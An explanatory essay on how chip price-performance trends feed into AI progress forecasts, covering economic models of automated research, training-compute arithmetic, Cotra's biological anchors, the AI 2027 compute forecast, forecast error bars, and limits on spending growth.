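Recent economic models treat hardware research in very different ways. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power, so their main model holds computing power fixed. In that model, better AI leads to better algorithms, which lead to better AI, but chips don't improve.

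In their calibration of this software loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. That is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

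Hardware enters the model only in an extended version, where better AI raises revenue or economic output, which pays for more chips, and the added chips make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software one. They assume that computing power grows in proportion to the output invested in it, and leave a separate hardware research sector to future work. If AI also improved chips, each dollar would buy more computing power and the loop would be stronger. The 15% threshold therefore does not show whether AI can speed up hardware progress, and it could be too high if AI does.

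*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. In a simple simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Growth can't literally be infinite, so this means that progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The result suggests that hardware research could matter without being fully automated, but it depends on full automation of software research, so it doesn't show that 5% automation would have much effect by itself.

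### The likely effect of today's tools

The research model gives a rough idea of how much current design tools could add. Fujitsu reported a range of productivity gains for writing RTL, and 25% is near the top of it. If AI made chip designers 25% more productive, and design accounted for 30% of all hardware research effort, total effort would rise by 7% (a factor of 1.25^0.3). With an r of 5 and a λ of 1, the doubling time would initially fall from 2 years to 1.87. After several decades, hardware would be 1.4 times as good as on the old trend, a lead of one year.

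If AI made designers ten times as productive, effort would double, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Hardware would then follow the path calculated earlier and be 7.6 times ahead after ten years. The share of 30% is a guess, and the gain could be much smaller if manufacturing research became the bottleneck. The gains customers have reported so far are too small to change the hardware trend noticeably, but a tenfold gain across chip design would change it within a few years if factories could keep up.

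## Using hardware trends to forecast AI capability

Forecasters who use hardware trends to predict AI progress usually start with training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. It is the product of three factors:

training compute = spending on computing × operations per dollar × share of peak speed achieved.

Spending here means the cost of the chip time that a training run uses, so a longer run counts as more spending. Operations per dollar is the number of operations a chip could perform over its life, divided by its price. For example, an H100 performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Over four years, or 126 million seconds, that comes to 1.25 × 10²³ operations. At a price of $26,000, each dollar buys 4.8 × 10¹⁸ of them. If a developer uses $50 million of chip time and reaches 40% of peak speed, the run performs

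(5 × 10⁷) × (4.8 × 10¹⁸) × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than this was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The example leaves out servers, electricity and buildings, so a real run of this size would cost more.

### How much of the growth comes from chips

The growth rates of the three factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses a growth rate of 5× a year for leading AI labs' training compute. If price-performance grows 1.49× a year, better chips account for ln 1.49 / ln 5, or about 25%, of that growth.

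The remaining growth is 5/1.49, or 3.4× a year, and nearly all of it has to come from spending. Running chips closer to their peak speed can't sustain that growth, because going from 20% to 70% of peak, the full range Epoch AI gives, would be a one-time gain of 3.5×.

OpenAI's plans fit this split. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The article projects that the leading labs' computing capacity will grow about fourfold. If spending triples and capacity quadruples, better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.33, or 21% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

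Better algorithms also matter, because cutting the operations needed to train a model to a third helps a developer as much as tripling its chips. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 15× a year.

If hardware progress doubled on a logarithmic scale, from 1.49× to 1.49², or 2.2×, a year, effective compute would grow about 22× a year instead of 15×. Developers would reach any given level in 13% less time (1 − ln 15 / ln 22.4). A 1,000-fold increase would take 2.2 years instead of 2.6, arriving about four months sooner. If chips stopped improving altogether, the same increase would take 3.0 years.

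The result changes with the growth rates. The table includes two slower hardware rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. The compute growth of 3.6× comes from Epoch AI data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post about researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. The algorithmic growth of 1.3× is the forecast's rate, as reported in that post.

| Hardware trend | Hardware, per year | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Chips' share of compute growth | Time saved if hardware progress doubles |
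|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, weighted by sales | 1.49× | 5× | 3× | 25% | 13% |
| Same, low end of the 90% interval | 1.36× | 5× | 3× | 19% | 10% |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 1.32× | 5× | 3× | 17% | 9% |
| Top GPUs, 2006–2021 | 1.26× | 5× | 3× | 15% | 8% |
| P100 to GB300, counting every operation equally | 1.70× | 5× | 3× | 33% | 16% |
| AI chips, slower compute growth | 1.49× | 3.6× | 3× | 31% | 14% |
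| AI chips, slower algorithms | 1.49× | 5× | 1.3× | 25% | 18% |

Training compute counts operations whatever their bit length, so the 1.70× rate would be the best match if developers trained in number formats with fewer and fewer bits. Even then, doubling hardware progress shortens the time needed by only 16%. These calculations hold spending and algorithmic progress fixed, so they leave out any effect of better chips on research.

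### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the amount of computing needed from several biological comparisons, such as the computing power of a human brain. She then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when developers could afford that amount. Her median date was 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022.

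Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, the same rate that Epoch AI later found for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Since 2023, the price-performance of AI chips has grown faster, doubling every 1.7 years. In 2022, Cotra forecast that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025. This was roughly ten times her original estimate, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had used, and developers had learned to use about 50% of peak speed instead of a third. Her forecast falls between the two figures for the H100 in the earlier example, which at 50% of peak speed delivers 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar with 16-bit numbers and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ with 8-bit numbers.

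Others were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's assumptions:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
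| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The tournament's questions didn't exactly match Cotra's. For instance, they were about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of operations per dollar and of the cost of the largest training run had already passed the superforecasters' figures for 2024. Using the superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar found that spending growth made the most difference, followed by chip prices.

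Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

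The error in algorithmic progress changes the forecast more than the error in hardware progress. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, and effective compute grows 3.6× a year, the rate Cotra expected according to Astral Codex Ten. Transformative AI would then arrive after 21.6 years. Raising hardware progress from 1.32× to 1.49× a year would make it arrive 1.9 years earlier, while raising algorithmic progress from 1.3× to 3× a year would make it arrive 8.5 years earlier.

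The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's model as little more than an assumption that Moore's Law would continue. That criticism would matter more for a forecast reaching far into the century. Cotra assumed that the price of computing could fall by about six orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, or about 20 doublings of price-performance, which would take until 2070 at the rate she assumed. By comparison, Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves fewer than eight doublings of energy efficiency after the H100. Cotra considered her hardware forecast the least robust part of the report, especially after 2040.

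### A ceiling on GPU speed

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when GPUs would stop improving. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress.

They then simulated 1,000 possible futures. In each one, transistors shrink until they reach a physical limit of at least 0.7 nanometres, and the number of cores grows until designers can no longer build a good core with fewer transistors. The median dates for these limits are 2030 and 2033. GPU speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

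Nvidia's Rubin reached about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2026, already above the bottom of the predicted range. That doesn't disprove the model, because Rubin uses two dies to reach this speed. But the forecast excludes matrix units, which perform most AI computation. Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, four times the top of the range.

The model also uses the nanometre figure in a node's name as a stand-in for transistor size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that the two had followed each other closely in the past, but the name is no longer a physical measurement. Transistors could plausibly reach their minimum size in the 2030s, but this model can't show how fast AI chips will be at that point.

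### The case against AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that slow chip progress was one of several reasons not to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. By AGI, they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to close at most two of those five orders of magnitude within 15 years.

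Current prices give a similar gap. At about $3 an hour per H100, $25 rents eight for an hour. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, 12,000 to 120,000 times fewer than the paper's estimate for a brain.

Their assumption that hardware will improve 100-fold in 15 years still looks reasonable. It requires growth of 36% a year. Growth of 32% would give a 64-fold gain, and 49% would give 400-fold. The difference between 100-fold and 400-fold is only 0.6 orders of magnitude, while their 80% range for how much computing AGI needs spans eight orders of magnitude, from 10,000 times less than a brain to 10,000 times more.

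They combined the two into a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043. They then multiplied this by the probabilities of nine other steps to get a 0.4% chance of AGI by that year. Even if the cost step were certain, the result would be only 2.5%, so most of their pessimism comes from the other steps.

Software has also cut costs much faster than chips have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Three years at that rate would bring a roughly 100- to 1,000-fold drop, as much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from hardware in 15 years or more. Chips improving 1.49× a year would explain only 17–25% of the decline. A forecast of AI costs therefore can't rest on chip prices alone, though cheaper test performance doesn't mean that all human work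 gets cheaper at the same rate.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. Its assumptions about chips were fairly ordinary. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected AI chip performance per unit of area to grow 1.35× a year, in line with Epoch AI's older trend, and the total area of chips produced to grow 1.65× a year. Together, these would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 2.25 each year. He also assumed that the leading company's share would grow 1.5× a year, so its own computing power would grow 3.4× a year.

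The table compares his forecast with what has happened, in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The figure for the actual stock comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 8, 2026. The sales growth figure also comes from Epoch AI.

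| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | More than 15 million |
| Yearly growth in new computing | 2.2–2.4× | About 2.5× since 2024 |
| Rubin's 16-bit speed, relative to an H100 | 6× | 4× |
| Rubin's bit-operations, relative to an H100 | 6× | 8.8× |
| Yearly growth in the leading company's computing | 3.4× | About 4× (expected for 2026) |

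The totals are close, but the forecast for Rubin was too high in 16-bit arithmetic and too low in bit-operations, the measure Dean used for the world's stock, because Nvidia devoted much more of the chip to shorter number formats. A forecast of total computing can therefore be accurate despite large errors about what the chips are good at.

Dean expected AI-assisted chip design to have little effect by the end of 2027. To account for it, he raised his estimate of the average new chip's performance per unit area from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9%. Even in a scenario known for rapid automation, nearly all the growth in computing power came from making more chips and from ordinary progress in their design.

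### Error bars for a hardware trend

A single growth rate hides how uncertain a forecast is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for calculating the uncertainty and tested it on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and chemicals. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's value = last year's value + average change + random shock.

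The shocks accumulate. If a shortage makes chips more expensive this year, the model's forecast applies the usual rate of improvement to the new price rather than returning to the old trend line.

A forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and the forecaster may have misjudged the average change because the historical record is short. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

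K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ term comes from new shocks and the τ²/m term from the misjudged average. The two are equal when τ equals m, for example when 15 years of data support a forecast 15 years ahead. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) appears because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same record.

Suppose price-performance has grown 32% a year for 15 years. The central forecast is then a 4-fold gain in five years and a 16-fold gain in ten. Farmer and Lafond found a K of 0.24 for transistor prices, which can serve as a rough value for AI chips. With 15 observations, the 90% range extends 1.76 × K × √(τ + τ²/m) on either side of the central forecast, on a logarithmic scale:

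- In five years, 1.76 × 0.24 × √(5 + 25/15) = 1.09, a factor of 3.0 in either direction.
- In ten years, 1.76 × 0.24 × √(10 + 100/15) = 1.72, a factor of 5.6 in either direction.

| Horizon | Central forecast | 90% range | 90% range if shocks are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4× | 1.3–12× | 2.3–6.9× |
| 10 years | 16× | 2.9–90× | 6.8–38× |

Growth of 49% a year would give a 7-fold gain in five years and a 54-fold gain in ten, both inside the main ranges. The ranges should probably be wider still, because one year's change tends to resemble the last. With the persistence Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistors, the ten-year range would be about 2.2-fold to 116-fold.

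The recent sales-weighted series is a weak basis for a long forecast. It covers less than three years, and this method's formula divides by zero when there are three yearly changes. Quarterly data would provide more observations, but the figures for neighbouring quarters depend on many of the same products and prices.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making a forecast at each past date from the previous five yearly changes and comparing it with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Once they allowed for persistence, the errors grew with the horizon about as the theory predicts. But they had removed 13 of the original 66 technologies because these hadn't clearly improved, so their results may understate the risk that an improving technology will stall, which is the main worry about Moore's Law.

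Wright's law bases forecasts on cumulative production instead of time, predicting that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a forecast from Moore's Law was too high or too low, one from Wright's law usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

A large error in a hardware forecast may cause only a small error in the timing of an AI forecast. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a hardware error that reaches a factor of 5.6 after ten years equals only about eight months of progress. The same error would shift the timing much more if spending stopped growing.

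### Changes the past can't predict

The random walk assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, but forecasters already know of several changes that may differ from them. The first is the end of gains from shorter number formats. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls further gains of this kind implausible, and finds that mixing formats makes progress look nearly twice as fast. Without format gains, growth would fall permanently, but the model's forecasts would reflect the drop only after several years of lower growth.

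Memory shortages are easier for the model to accommodate. The price increases of 17–63% calculated earlier equal 0.7 to 2.0 typical yearly shocks, which is well within its range. A change in Nvidia's profit margin could have a larger effect. If competition halved the price of its chips, price-performance would jump by 2.9 typical shocks in one year. Buyers would benefit, but the jump would not measure how fast the technology was improving.

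Power is different because it can limit how many chips a company runs, however cheap they are. Dean expected AI data centers to need 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about four times as much as in 2025. When electricity is the scarcest input, the relevant equation is

computing per second = power × operations per joule × share of peak speed achieved.

The forecast then depends on energy efficiency instead of price-performance. The peak speed per watt of Nvidia's chips in 16-bit arithmetic has barely improved since the H100, so a developer who needs that precision would gain much less than the price trend suggests.

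Very large training runs may also reach a limit that more money can't remove, because a model learns in steps that each need the result of the last, and adding chips can only shorten a step so far. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the minimum time per step would still allow runs of at least about 3 × 10³⁰ operations on modern GPUs. Runs that grew 5× a year from 10²⁶ operations in early 2025 would reach that size around 2031. Faster connections between chips would raise this limit, but more operations per dollar would not.

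### From compute to capability

Even a perfect forecast of training compute wouldn't be enough to predict what AI can do. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and the more capable GPT-5 within six months of each other in 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute. This is likely because additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought more improvement per dollar than training another very large model would have.

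In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training rewards the successful attempts. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay written when these methods were new, noted the lack of public evidence that they scaled far or worked much beyond competition mathematics and programming. Agents now fix bugs in large hardware projects, which is some evidence that the methods work more broadly. It is still hard to judge from outside the labs how much more improvement each additional operation will bring.

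Models can also improve their answers by using more computing after training, for instance by reasoning for longer or trying several solutions. Astral Codex Ten notes that the length of tasks AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers adopted this approach. Better chips make the extra computing cheaper, but slowly. If operations per dollar grow 1.49× a year, it would take 5.8 years of hardware progress alone before a model could use ten times as many operations per answer at the same price.

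AI companies also divide their compute among many uses. Dean expected the leading company in 2027 to devote about 20% to training runs, 20% to serving customers, 20% to generating training data and 35% to research experiments. If this is roughly right, training compute grows at a different rate from total compute whenever the company changes the split. A chip that excels at answering queries could also speed up research without making the next training run larger.

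Effective compute is therefore a better guide than chip speed, but it doesn't measure capability. Researchers have to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from past results, and that rate can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, according to Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters also have to decide how much effective compute a new ability requires. Cotra tried to estimate this using biological comparisons, but hardware data can't show whether they were right.

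### When spending can no longer triple

Chips could matter more in the 2030s because spending can't keep growing at its current rate. If OpenAI tripled its $50 billion in spending every year, it would spend more than $1 trillion in 2029. Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a cluster and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It adds that training runs could still grow 5× a year for a while, because a lab can devote more of its existing chips to them.

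Factory capacity may impose a similar limit. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65× to around 1.25× a year after 2027, when AI chips would use much more of TSMC's advanced capacity. If performance for a given chip area kept growing 1.35× a year, those gains would account for 57% of the growth in new computing, up from 37%.

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would eventually grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. The table applies that rate to all the spending in the equation and shows several possibilities for the other factors. Only the first row uses current rates.

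| Scenario | Spending | Chips | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time saved if hardware progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 3.4× | 1.49× | 3× | 15× | 13% |
| Spending slows | 1.03× | 1.49× | 3× | 4.6× | 21% |
| Spending and algorithms slow | 1.03× | 1.49× | 1.5× | 2.3× | 32% |
| All three slow | 1.03× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.9× | 23% |

If only spending slows, training compute grows about 1.5× a year instead of 5×, and a 1,000-fold increase takes 16 years instead of 4.3. Better chips then supply 93% of the growth, mostly because spending, previously the largest source, no longer contributes much.

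There is also a good case that algorithms will matter most. They improve 3× a year, which is 2.75 times as fast as chips on a logarithmic scale, and they would supply 72% of the growth in effective compute after spending slowed. Companies can also run a better algorithm on chips they already own, without waiting for new ones to be manufactured.

The strength of this case depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without rapid growth in computing power. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and some improvements appear only at a large scale. If fewer or smaller experiments cut algorithmic progress to 1.5× a year, chips and algorithms would contribute almost equally. If AI systems could find better algorithms with the computing power already available, chip progress would have much less effect on when new capabilities arrive.
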